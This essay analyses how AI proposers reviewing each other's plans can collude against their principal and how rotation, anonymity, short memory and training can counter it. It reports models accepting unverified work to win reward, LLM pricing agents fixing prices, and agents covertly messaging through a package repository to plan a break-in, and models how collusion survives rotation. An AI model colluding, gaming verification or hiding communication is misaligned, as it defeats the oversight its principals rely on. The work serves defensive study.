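# Rotation, anonymity and short memory as defences against collusion among AI proposers

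## How repeated play lets AI proposers collude

Rotation, anonymity and short memory are three ways of arranging a group of AI models so that they check one another honestly. The person or organisation in charge, called the principal, asks several models, called proposers, to suggest what to do next and lets them point out flaws in one another's proposals. This suits work that the principal cannot easily judge alone, such as a long software change or a security plan, because a rival model may notice what a busy human would miss. It only works if proposers report the flaws they find. Proposers collude when they act together against the principal's interest, with or without an agreement, and the principal then has no check on their proposals.

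Economists have studied collusion among firms for decades, and they explain it by repetition. Two firms that compete only once have a strong reason to undercut each other, but if they compete every week they can keep prices high, because each expects to lose profit next week if it cuts its price today. A repeated game is a situation that the same players face many times, so that what they do now can be rewarded or punished later. AI proposers that serve the same principal day after day can play such a game.

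### One round between two proposers

Suppose a company asks two models, A and B, for plans to move its customer database to new servers. Each model can pad its plan with more computing time and a bigger budget than the job needs, and keep quiet about the padding in the other's plan. Or it can be candid by writing a lean plan and telling the company what is wrong with the rival's. If both pad and stay silent, the company sees two plans that roughly agree, and each model earns 3 points. If both are candid, neither plan is padded and each model earns 1. If only one is candid, it wins the job and earns 4, while the other earns 0.

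| | B pads and stays silent | B is candid |
|---|---|---|
| **A pads and stays silent** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A is candid** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Candour is A's best choice whatever B does. It earns A 4 points instead of 3 if B pads, and 1 point instead of 0 if B is candid. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Candour is dominant for B as well, so in a single round the company gets two lean plans and honest criticism of both. The table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the principal wants the proposers to fail to cooperate.

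The payoffs are illustrative rather than measured. Only their order matters for the single round, but the threshold worked out below depends on their size. A language model has no profits, so "payoff" here means whatever its training or prompt makes it pursue, such as a reward during training, the principal's approval, or winning as many jobs as possible. It can also be a score on the screen, like the ten points per correct verdict in the reviewing game in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026). If training has made a model pursue only the principal's interest, these payoffs do not describe it and it has no reason to collude.

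### The grim trigger

If A and B will meet again on later jobs, how much those jobs matter now depends on the discount factor, d, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. A point in the next round is worth d points now, and a point in the round after that is worth d². The discount factor includes the chance that there is a next round. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that a game with a constant chance of ending behaves like an endless game between less patient players. A proposer that cares equally about every job, but expects only a 60 per cent chance of another one, has a d of 0.6.

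The simplest way to sustain collusion is the grim trigger, a strategy in which each player colludes until someone defects and then never colludes again. The idea goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). In the running example, both proposers pad and stay silent until one of them is candid, and both are candid in every round after that.

To see whether this holds, compare what A earns by going along with what it earns by breaking ranks today. Going along brings 3 points in every round:

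3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

Breaking ranks brings 4 points today and 1 point in every round from then on:

4 + d + d² + … = 4 + d/(1 − d)

Collusion holds if 3/(1 − d) is at least 4 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3. By breaking ranks, A gains one point today but loses two in each later round, so collusion holds only if later rounds carry enough weight. Going along is worth 6 points against 5 for breaking ranks when d = 0.5, but only 3.75 against 4.25 when d = 0.2.

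A threshold of one third is easy to meet. A proposer that cares equally about every job meets it if there is at least a one in three chance of another job after each one, which comes to an average of half a further job. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the principal made exposing a padded plan worth 5 points instead of 4, the threshold would rise to one half. Rasmusen also gets one half from his own numbers. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) get the same figure for two identical firms that share a market in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission.

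A threat of punishment also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the loss be large enough to deter and that, once someone stops colluding, it be in the others' interest to punish them. The grim trigger easily meets the second condition. Its punishment is mutual candour, which is already each proposer's best choice in a single round, so neither gives anything up by punishing.

All of this assumes that nobody knows which job will be the last. If the proposers knew, both would be candid on that job whatever had happened before. Candour on the job before it could then not be punished later, so both would be candid there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

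### What the folk theorem does and does not claim

The grim trigger is a special case of a broader result, the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, a repeated game can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player does better, on average, than the worst the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for players who discount the future, with an extra technical condition when there are more than two players. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restates the theorem and makes explicit an assumption the grim trigger relies on, that everyone observes perfectly what everyone else has done.

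In the running example, a candid proposer always earns at least 1 point. Patient proposers could sustain 3 points each by always padding, or 2 each by padding on every other job. They could also sustain an unequal deal in which B tolerates A occasionally exposing it, provided that B still averages more than the 1 point it could guarantee itself by being candid.

The theorem allows so many equilibria that it predicts behaviour poorly. Two proposers that are always candid are also in equilibrium, at any discount factor, because neither gains by being the only one to pad. Rasmusen calls it meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, since almost any behaviour does. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists can say little about how a given industry settles on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one. The theorem establishes that collusion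 is possible among patient proposers, but whether two actual models would start colluding, and how soon, is an empirical question.

Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, argues more confidently that agents built on language models are patient enough to sustain collusion because they are designed to maximise discounted future rewards. That seems too quick. A model in use need not be computing a discounted sum, and we have to watch it play to find out how much weight it gives to later rounds. Some evidence also suggests that threats matter less in practice than in theory. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) put pretrained pricing programs in pairs, found no sign of credible threats between them, and suggested that realistic collusion may not rely on threats at all. Luo and colleagues likewise trace collusion between language models to remembered feedback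 about which verdicts earned reward. The grim trigger therefore explains clearly how collusion could hold, but it is only a tentative description of what current models do. If models also collude for other reasons, removing the threat of punishment will leave some of the collusion in place.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate and agree on it. For example, model A might promise, in a comment that model B can read, to leave B's budget alone if B leaves A's alone. Ghaemi reports that language-model agents in simulated auctions quickly formed cartels once they had a chat channel. They took turns winning, watched for cheating, and responded to it by bidding competitively for a while.

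Proposers can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages. Proposer A doesn't mention proposer B's padding on Monday, B doesn't mention A's on Tuesday, and they continue because both benefit. Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" might be the better legal term, since nobody has colluded in the legal sense.

This difference matters a great deal in American competition law. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that courts look for an agreement, and plaintiffs almost always need evidence of communication to prove one. He concludes that two pricing programs that learned to collude on their own would not be breaking the law as it stands. A principal has no reason to make the same distinction, since two padded plans cost the company the same whether or not A and B communicated about them.

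The difference does matter for the choice of remedy, because cutting the channel between proposers can stop an explicit deal but not a tacit one. The channel can also be hard to cut. Luo and colleagues recount a case from July 2026, during an internal OpenAI security evaluation, in which agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other found a way to leave messages in a software package repository. They used the messages to plan a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

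Where collusion rests on rewards and punishments, both forms have the same weak point, which is that the parties must enforce it themselves. Harrington compares collusion to a contract with no court behind it, which the parties enforce by making how they treat each other later depend on how each behaves now. He defines collusion by that link, so high prices alone do not count. Two proposers that pad only because they share a bad habit from training would fall outside his definition, though they would still be failing the principal.

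### What enforcement needs

A can punish B only if it meets B again, recognises it, and learns and remembers what B did. Each of these four conditions has a measure that removes it.

| What punishment needs | Measure that removes it |
|---|---|
| Meeting the partner again | Rotation: changing which models propose |
| Recognising the partner | Anonymity: hiding the proposers' identities from one another |
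| Learning what the partner did | Hiding past proposals and their outcomes |
| Remembering it | Limiting memory, or wiping it between pieces of work |

Other lists are longer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws its list from research on cartels and adds high stakes, barriers that keep newcomers out, and weak outside monitoring. The list by Eric Drexler, an AI safety researcher, extends beyond repeated play. Punishing a particular partner requires all four conditions in the table, so in theory removing any one of them is enough to prevent it. The measures are combined because each tends to remove its condition only partly.

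Meeting again is the most basic of the four. If A will never see B again, only the current round remains in the grim-trigger sum, and candour is the better choice in that round. If the two may meet again after a gap, the punishment comes later and counts for less; how much less depends on the size of the pool from which the principal draws its proposers. Governments have used this delay against human suppliers. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which buys vaccines in bulk. This makes each auction worth more and the next one further off, so a supplier gains more by undercutting and its rivals wait longer to retaliate.

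Recognition matters because agents can only punish a cheater they can identify. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) describes a population of anonymous agents that play in pairs and can leave for a new partner at any time. If nobody can check a newcomer's history, an agent can cheat, leave, and cheat the next partner. This is bad for the agents, but among AI proposers it is good for the principal because the cooperation it undermines is collusion.

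However, cooperation can re-emerge. In one of their examples, two agents who fully cooperate earn 8 points each per round, and one who cheats earns 17. If every new pair must first play a round worth 1 point and a round worth 2, an agent that cheats in the third round and then starts again with a new partner averages about 6.7 points per round, less than the 8 it would have earned by staying. Having to rebuild trust with a stranger deters cheating, as punishment did before. This requires that a pair can stay together for as long as both wish, so a principal can prevent it by assigning partners itself and changing them repeatedly. Anonymity also doesn't rule out punishment, because a proposer that cannot tell who cheated can still punish everyone it meets.

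A proposer can infer what its partner did from its own payoff, even if it never sees the partner's proposal. If B pads and earns 0 instead of 3, it knows that A was candid. The principal therefore has to hide, or at least blur, outcomes as well as proposals. Ivaldi and colleagues consider firms that cannot tell a rival's price cut from a slump in demand. Collusion is harder and more limited in that case, but firms can sometimes sustain it by answering any bad result with a price war long enough to deter cheating, then returning to high prices. Observation is also limited in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), whose setting is closer to that of the proposers. It models researchers who offer to review each other's papers and inflate the scores, with a grim trigger to deter betrayal. The trigger fires only if the victim can observe the betrayal, which means that the partner actually received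 the victim's paper and reviewed it honestly.

AI proposers differ from firms most in their memory. A regulator can't make a sales director forget last year's price war, but a proposer's memory of earlier jobs is largely text that someone chose to keep and feed back to it, and the principal can choose otherwise. Ghaemi thinks memory speeds up tacit collusion, since agents that can look back on failed price wars may learn a general rule against cutting prices. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), where pairs of language models kept their full history, collusion continued after the incentive that had produced it was gone. Shortening the record may not be enough, because a proposer can play the grim trigger strategy with very little memory. To follow the rule "pad only if we both padded last time", it has to remember only one round.

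## Checking whether the proposers are in a repeated game

A principal that suspects collusion should find out what sustains it before redesigning anything. Rotation, anonymity and short memory only remove the threat of punishment, so if the proposers collude for another reason, the principal could adopt all three and still receive padded plans. To check, the principal can trace which of the four conditions for punishment the deployment meets, and have one proposer deliberately deviate from the suspected collusion to see whether the others then treat it differently.

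### Tracing the four conditions

The company with the customer database can check most of this in its records. Its job history shows how often A and B have worked on the same job and how much time passes between their shared jobs. Two models that work together every week easily exceed the one-in-three threshold of the running example.

Whether A can recognise B, learn what B proposed earlier and remember past jobs depends on the text A receives. The company can print everything A receives at the start of a job, including any files A can open, and look for B's name, B's earlier proposals (or scores from which A could infer them), and notes A left for itself.

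In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pricing experiment in which each seller's prompt listed up to 100 recent rounds, with the seller's own price, sales and profit beside its opponent's price. The prompt also repeated the plan the seller had written in the previous round. With a single fixed opponent, even this little text is enough to meet all four conditions.

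The company should also look for side channels, including channels to agents that are not proposers. The auction cartels that Ghaemi describes formed over a chat channel, and closing such a channel may not be enough. A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes similar auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. When the experimenter stopped sellers from messaging one another, some fixed prices with a buyer instead ("I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52"). In the company's case, any agent that both A and B can write to, such as one that manages a shared task list, could play the buyer's role.

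If one of the four conditions is missing, the principal should look for another cause. If all four hold, punishment is possible, but the trace cannot show that it happens.

### Planting a breach

Economists developed a test for punishment using pricing programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied programs that use Q-learning, which means each program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Pairs of these programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier level. The researchers interpreted this as a finite punishment followed by a return to cooperation. *Convergence to collusion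 in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the two programs matched each other's prices after one period of punishment and raised them step by step. Neither result is a grim trigger, because under a grim trigger prices would never have recovered.

To adapt the test, the company would have A write a lean plan on one job and report the padding in B's, then watch what B does next. It also needs to know what B would have done without this breach, which is easier to find out with language models than with firms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reset a simulation to an earlier point, changed one thing and reran it. The company can copy both proposers' memories at the end of a job, then run one copy with the breach and another without it. It can repeat each run several times because a model's answers vary.

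In the running example, B punishes A by reporting padding in A's plans that it had ignored for weeks, so punishment would look like an improvement. The company should therefore count how many of the flaws in A's later plans B reports, preferably using flaws the company planted, so that it knows the total. It should do the same for a third proposer, C. If B starts reporting flaws in A's plans but stays silent about those in C's, that looks like punishment aimed at A.

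The rival's response could also be a reaction to any surprise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced undercut on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs after switching their learning off. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old pattern, much as in the original study. Then they forced one program to raise its price, which no cartel would want to punish. The rival's price still fell in 960 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, every starting point led back to the same prices, so prices in those pairs would have returned to their high level after any disturbance.

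Their other tests are also evidence against deterrence. When they matched the programs with a scripted grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods and lost its cooperation for good. A single undercut did lose money in 92 per cent of the pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the programs kept prices high because they had stopped trying anything else. The best possible departure from the high price, calculated exactly against each partner, would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average.

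Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a real punishment rule may respond to any departure, including an upward one, so the price-rise result is not conclusive on its own. Their programs were also lookup tables that remembered one round, and language models may behave differently. The same controls can still be used on proposers. The company can have A depart harmlessly from routine, for instance by praising B's plan at unusual length, and see whether B reacts as it did to the breach. It can also replace A with a script that is always candid, always pads, or plays grim trigger, and see whether B can tell them apart.

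It can also pair B with a stranger. If, from the first job, B doesn't report the stranger's padding, its silence does not depend on an arrangement with A. But if B does report the padding, that doesn't prove that a threat had kept it silent with A. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from separately trained pairs, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level, even though the original pairs had shown no working system of punishment.

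### Collusion in a peer-verification game

The peer-verification game in Luo and colleagues' *PROVE* is closer to the proposers' situation than pricing is. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its peer's complete work log. But the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a log usually runs to between 3,000 and 17,000, so the complete log never arrives and the agents are only permitted to reject.

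After the verdicts, each agent gets 10 points if its verdict on its peer's work was correct, and another 10 if its peer's verdict on its own work was correct. It also learns which verdicts were wrong, then writes a private reflection that it can read in later episodes. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log.

In the first episode, the base model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the rule and never accepted without the log. Its peer's work was usually correct, so the feedback marked 91 per cent of its rejections as wrong. After such feedback, 78 per cent of its reflections loosened the rule, for example by accepting a plausible answer when the log was too long to send. Agents that had written such a reflection accepted without the log in the next episode 72 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for agents that had not. Once the game had rewarded an agent for an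 unsupported acceptance, it accepted again 98 per cent of the time.

Collusion first appeared between the second and sixth episodes. Over ten runs of ten episodes, 65.0 per cent of the episodes were collusive, and from the seventh episode on almost all were. Luo and colleagues also scored ten released models from records published by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who introduced the game. The models' collusion rates ranged from 14.0 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85.0 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82.0 per cent of episodes. Each figure is based on only ten runs, so small differences between models mean little, but the full range is too wide to be due to chance.

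### Why accepting pays without a threat

Luo and colleagues' Proposition 1 explains the drift. Suppose an agent has no log and its peer's work is correct with probability p. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore earns more points on average whenever p is above one half. The base model solved 87% of the tasks, and with p at 0.87, an unsupported acceptance earns 8.7 points on average and a rejection earns 1.3.

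In the verification game, accepting unchecked work earns an agent the most points even in a single round, regardless of the peer's verdict or any later episode. Padding in the running example, by contrast, was worthwhile only if the proposers expected to meet again. Even an agent with a discount factor of zero would accept unchecked work once it put points before the rule. The agents need several episodes only because they start by obeying the rule and learn from the feedback that this loses them points.

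This collusion is therefore a habit learned from feedback, and the folk theorem does not explain it. That conclusion goes further than Luo and colleagues, who establish the incentive but do not set out to look for punishment. One objection is that each agent also gains 10 points when its peer accepts its correct work, so the agents could bargain by withholding acceptance from each other. In a rare lapse by a model that Luo and colleagues had trained to follow the rule, one agent wrote that it might accept its peer's work if the peer accepted its own.

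Another of their experiments is close to a planted breach. They paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always rejected. If agents withheld acceptance as a punishment, the untrained agent should have started to reject a partner that kept rejecting its correct work. It accepted without the log in 69.0 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent with an untrained partner. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 5.5, so a modest reaction remains possible. This is also a weaker test than a breach in the middle of a run, because the trained agent rejected from the start and so never broke an established arrangement.

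Incentives also don't explain why the ten released models differ so much in how much they collude. All of them solved between 82 and 91.5 per cent of their tasks, so accepting was far better than rejecting for every one. Gemma 4 31B solved 86 per cent and still colluded far less than the others. Models evidently differ in how readily they break a rule for a better score, and a principal can measure that before choosing proposers.

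The two kinds of collusion call for different remedies, and a principal can tell them apart by how they respond to a few changes.

| | Enforced collusion | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|
| **What sustains it** | Fear of what a partner will do later | Feedback that rewarded silence or easy approval |
| **After a planted breach** | Partners change their conduct towards whoever broke ranks | Little or no change |
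| **With a new partner** | The proposers must build it again | It can carry over |
| **On a job known to be the last** | It should stop | It continues |
| **Main remedy** | Remove one of the four conditions | Change the feedback or train the model |

Rotation works poorly against habitual collusion because a model keeps the habit when its partner changes. In *Sticky Collusion*, agents kept accepting unverified work after a change of partner. Limiting memory can help against both habitual collusion and collusion enforced by retaliation. It erases the record of a partner's past behaviour that an agent needs in order to retaliate, and it erases the reflections in which an agent justified ignoring the rule. However, a model with a wiped memory can learn the same habit again if the same feedback continues.

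A real deployment may contain both kinds. Two proposers could learn from approval scores that silence is rewarded, and later also come to fear what a candid partner would do to them.

### Training the habit out

The obvious repair is to make a wrong acceptance cost more. Luo and colleagues show why a fixed penalty is unreliable. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong rejection loses 1, while accepting bad work loses 1 + λ, where λ is an extra penalty for the harm done. Without the log, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting is worth (1 − p) − p. Accepting still pays more unless λ is at least

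(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87 the penalty must be about 11, at p = 0.95 it must be 36, and at p = 0.99 it must be 196. The better the proposers are at their work, the harsher the penalty has to be, so the principal would need to know p to set it.

*PROVE* instead rewards the evidence behind a verdict. If the log arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If it did not arrive, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the peer's work is correct. Without a log, the payoffs don't depend on the probability p, so rejecting is better at any level of competence. An agent can earn more by obtaining the log and judging it correctly, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy. A program compares text to check whether the log arrived, so no model has to judge that.

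Luo and colleagues used this reward to train a small set of added weights on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They gave the agents the same memory and discouraging feedback as before, and used the new reward only in training. On ten task sequences not used in training, collusion fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent of episodes, and the model solved 86.5 per cent of its tasks, against 87.0 per cent before. The interval around that half-point difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a small drop in performance remains possible. When the log could be sent and did arrive, the trained model accepted the work in 92.3 per cent of cases, against 92.0 per cent before training, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

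After a rejection that the feedback marked as wrong, the trained model still wrote a reflection that loosened the rule in 32 per cent of cases, but it acted on them only 9 per cent of the time. When training covered only the reviewing and not the agents' own tasks, task success after four rounds was 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for the untrained model. Rewarding the agents for their own tasks as well removed that loss and reduced collusion further.

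A principal doesn't have to train every proposer. When only one of the two agents had the training, both accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 65.0 per cent for an untrained pair. The principal must be able to change at least one model's weights, and it needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as "Approve a migration plan only after the cost estimator has run on it". A program couldn't check "Approve a plan only if it is not wasteful" in the same way, because someone has to judge what counts as waste, and most criticism of proposals requires that kind of judgement. Luo and colleagues tested a single game with two agents, and we don't yet know whether the training transfers to other rules.

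### Pricing games, where the future matters more

Experiments on pricing give more support to the enforcement account. Fish and colleagues had two language models set prices against each other for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Prices rose well above the competitive level, which is what self-interested sellers would charge in a single round. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a passage about avoiding price wars, the model set a higher price than it had the first time. Concern about retaliation was therefore part of what kept prices high, but nobody has shown that it has this effect in the verification game.

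Fish and colleagues also found that a model tended to lower its price after its rival cut prices and raise it after its rival raised them, which is consistent with reward and punishment. Plain imitation would produce the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker than that from the altered notes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found milder collusion. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With slightly different wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

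The most direct test of patience comes from Keppo and colleagues. They start from a grim-trigger model like the one in the running example and add a probability, ρ, that a seller notices when its rival defects. With the running example's payoffs, their formula implies that collusion requires patience of at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). This threshold is one third if a proposer notices every defection and one half if it notices half of them, while no amount of patience is enough if it notices none.

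The researchers then had copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. They gave each seller a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in the prompt and did not tell the sellers to punish anyone. A run ended early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
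| Two that value only the present round | about 0% |
| One patient, one that values only the present round | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

Patience and information about the rival both mattered, as the theory predicts. Diversity helped only when the sellers worked in very different ways. The Q-learning program did not respond to the language model's attempts to hold prices steady, but a smaller language model from the same family learned to follow the larger one. Mixing large and small versions of one model therefore probably gives a principal little protection. Keppo and colleagues did not pair language models from different developers in these tests, so their results don't show how much that would help.

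Larger groups also seemed to collude less, though the published figure for five sellers understates their collusion. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36 per cent above the competitive level for three patient sellers, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five, but they measured all of these against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their own demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so the five sellers' price of $1.51 was still some 15 per cent above it. The same formula gives a monopoly price of $2.00 for three sellers, exactly the price the three settled on, so adding a third seller did nothing to prevent collusion.

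Each condition had only ten runs, because a full run took two to three days of computing. The differences between the main conditions are large and consistent enough to be credible despite the small sample, but their size may not carry over to other models. With GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition, two patient sellers priced 57 per cent above the competitive level, and hiding the rival's prices from one seller reduced this only to 42 per cent.

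The results also do not establish that the models weighed future punishment. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify the mechanism. When they told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices dropped to 29 per cent below the competitive level, so close to cost that the sellers earned almost nothing. That looks more like obedience to an instruction than a calculation about the future, and obedience may also explain some of the effect of patience. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when sellers were told to discount the future, although telling a seller to ignore the future altogether is a more extreme case.

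A principal can use the same manipulation as an easy second check, alongside the planted breach. It can run copies of a job in which it tells the proposers that they will not work together again, and compare the padding with that in ordinary copies. If the padding shrinks, the prospect of working together again was helping to sustain it, and the measures against repeated play are worth their drawbacks. If the padding does not shrink, the principal should first look at what its own feedback has been rewarding.

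## Rotating which models propose

When proposers collude because they expect to work together again, the principal can make repeat pairings rare. The company with the customer database can keep a pool of models and change which two propose, instead of giving every job to A and B. It has to choose the size of the pool, how to pick from it, how often to change the proposers, and whether to replace one at a time or both together.

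### How large the pool must be

Suppose that the company draws two models at random from a pool of N for every job. The pool contains N(N − 1)/2 different pairs, so the chance that a given pair gets the next job is

q = 2/(N(N − 1))

Suppose too that the models recognise one another and that, if A exposes B, only B punishes A for it. The other models go on colluding with A. Exposing B still gains A 1 point today and still costs it 2 points on every later job that it shares with B, but they share only a fraction q of the later jobs. The expected loss is therefore

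2q(d + d² + d³ + …) = 2qd/(1 − d)

Collusion holds if this loss is at least as large as the 1-point gain, which means that

d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

For a fixed pair, q = 1 and the formula gives a threshold of one third, as before. A pool of six models contains 15 pairs, which raises the threshold to 0.88, and a pool of ten raises it to 0.96. A proposer that weights every job equally and expects about a hundred more has a discount factor of 0.99. It could still collude in a pool of 20, so the company would need at least 21 models to deter it. Rotation raises the discount factor that collusion requires, but the threshold stays below 1 in any finite pool, so sufficiently patient proposers can still collude.

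The figures also depend on why later jobs count for less. If they count for less because the company might end the project, that risk comes with every job, including those A sits out, and the formula is right. But a language model does not run between calls, so idle time need not make it discount later jobs more. If A discounts only from one of its own jobs to the next, the jobs it sits out don't affect the calculation, and it meets B on one in every N − 1 of its own jobs. The threshold is then (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is much lower.

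| Models in the pool | Different pairs | Threshold, counting every job | Threshold, counting only a model's own jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 21 | 210 | 0.991 | 0.91 |

On the second count, the company would need 200 models to deter a proposer with a discount factor of 0.99. I doubt any company has 200 models that can plan a database migration, and even 21 would be hard to find without accepting weaker ones.

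Other design choices can undo part of the gain. If the company asks three models to propose on each job instead of two, any pair meets three times as often. If a shared record lets every model see which one stopped colluding, the whole pool can punish A, and the threshold for six models falls from 0.88 to 0.6.

### Random draws and timetables

A timetable could go through the fifteen pairs in a pool of six in a fixed order, so that A and B meet on every fifteenth job. On the arithmetic alone, this works slightly better than a random draw. A and B could collude under the draw with a discount factor of 0.88, but the timetable raises this to 0.93, because d¹⁵ has to reach one third. The draw makes collusion easier because it sometimes pairs A and B again on the next job, and an earlier punishment is a stronger deterrent to cheating on each other.

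The models can learn a timetable. Even if the company hides their names from one another, A can work out who its partner is from the job number. A timetable also makes favours easier to plan, since A can ignore B's padding on job 3 in the expectation that B can return the favour on job 18. Under a random draw, neither can predict when they will next be paired, or whether they will be paired again before the project ends.

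In practice, scheduled rotations also tend to be too infrequent. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes how customs administrations move officials between offices at regular intervals to prevent corruption. Between moves, an official can deal with the same traders repeatedly.

The company can combine the spacing of a timetable with the uncertainty of a draw by picking pairs at random but barring any pair that worked together on one of the last five jobs. In a pool of six, this raises the threshold from 0.88 to about 0.92, and A and B still cannot tell which job they will share next. For a principal that also wants to hide identities, this is a better choice than a strict timetable.

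### How often to change

So far the company has changed the pair after every job, but it may not want to, because a model that has just planned half of a migration has information that its replacement would have to gather. Suppose that after each job the company keeps A and B together with probability r, and otherwise separates them for good. A shared future job is then worth rd instead of d, and collusion holds if rd is at least one third.

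If the proposers are very patient, the company therefore has to keep r below about one third, which means splitting a pair after at least two jobs in three. On average, a pair would then share at most one and a half jobs before the company split them. Monthly rotation would do almost nothing to prevent collusion between two models that work together every day.

The calculation changes if A and B know exactly when they will part. If they know they will share five jobs and never meet again, the usual reasoning backward from the fifth job implies that both should be candid on all five. But this protects the company only if each model reasons this way and expects the other to do the same. Forming a new pair for every job protects the company without relying on that reasoning.

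### Replacing one proposer or both

Replacing one proposer at a time preserves some working knowledge, but it can also preserve collusion. Economists study this in overlapping-generations games, in which players serve limited, overlapping terms. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, compare this to an organisation with a fixed retirement age, where employees of different ages work side by side.

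Suppose that every model in the running example serves ten jobs, the first five with its predecessor and the last five with its successor. A model cannot be punished after its last job, but collusion can survive if the pair makes that job the departing model's reward. On the first four jobs they share, both pad and stay silent. On the fifth, the newcomer pads again, while the departing model writes a lean plan, exposes the newcomer and earns 4 points. The newcomer earns nothing on that job but will collect the same reward from its own successor.

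If all ten jobs count equally, neither model gains by breaking this arrangement. A departing model that exposes its partner early gains 1 point, but loses at least 3 if the newcomer responds by being candid on the final job. A newcomer that refuses to take its turn at zero also gains 1 point, but loses 11 if its successor responds by being candid on all five of their shared jobs. The company would receive two padded plans on four jobs out of five for as long as it kept hiring, even though no model stays for more than ten jobs.

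Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that a long-lived organisation can get its short-lived members to cooperate more than they otherwise would. He also showed that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, much as the newcomer here takes the unrewarded job. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for such games, under which players can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if their terms and the overlaps between them are long enough.

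Kim and Morooka also show that when players discount the future, a longer overlap never reduces the range of average payoffs they can reach and usually expands it. The same job is worth a different amount to a model starting its term than to one finishing, so the two can trade favours across time. Not every payoff in that range is an equilibrium payoff, but a principal that staggers its replacements has good reason to keep the overlaps short.

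However, the arrangement in the example works only if each successor knows what happened before it arrived. A successor that starts without its predecessor's notes cannot punish a newcomer for having refused its turn. The newcomer can then refuse safely, the departing model loses its reward, and the collusion breaks down from the end of the overlap backwards. The company can achieve much the same by replacing both proposers at once, so that neither model is left to pass the practice on.

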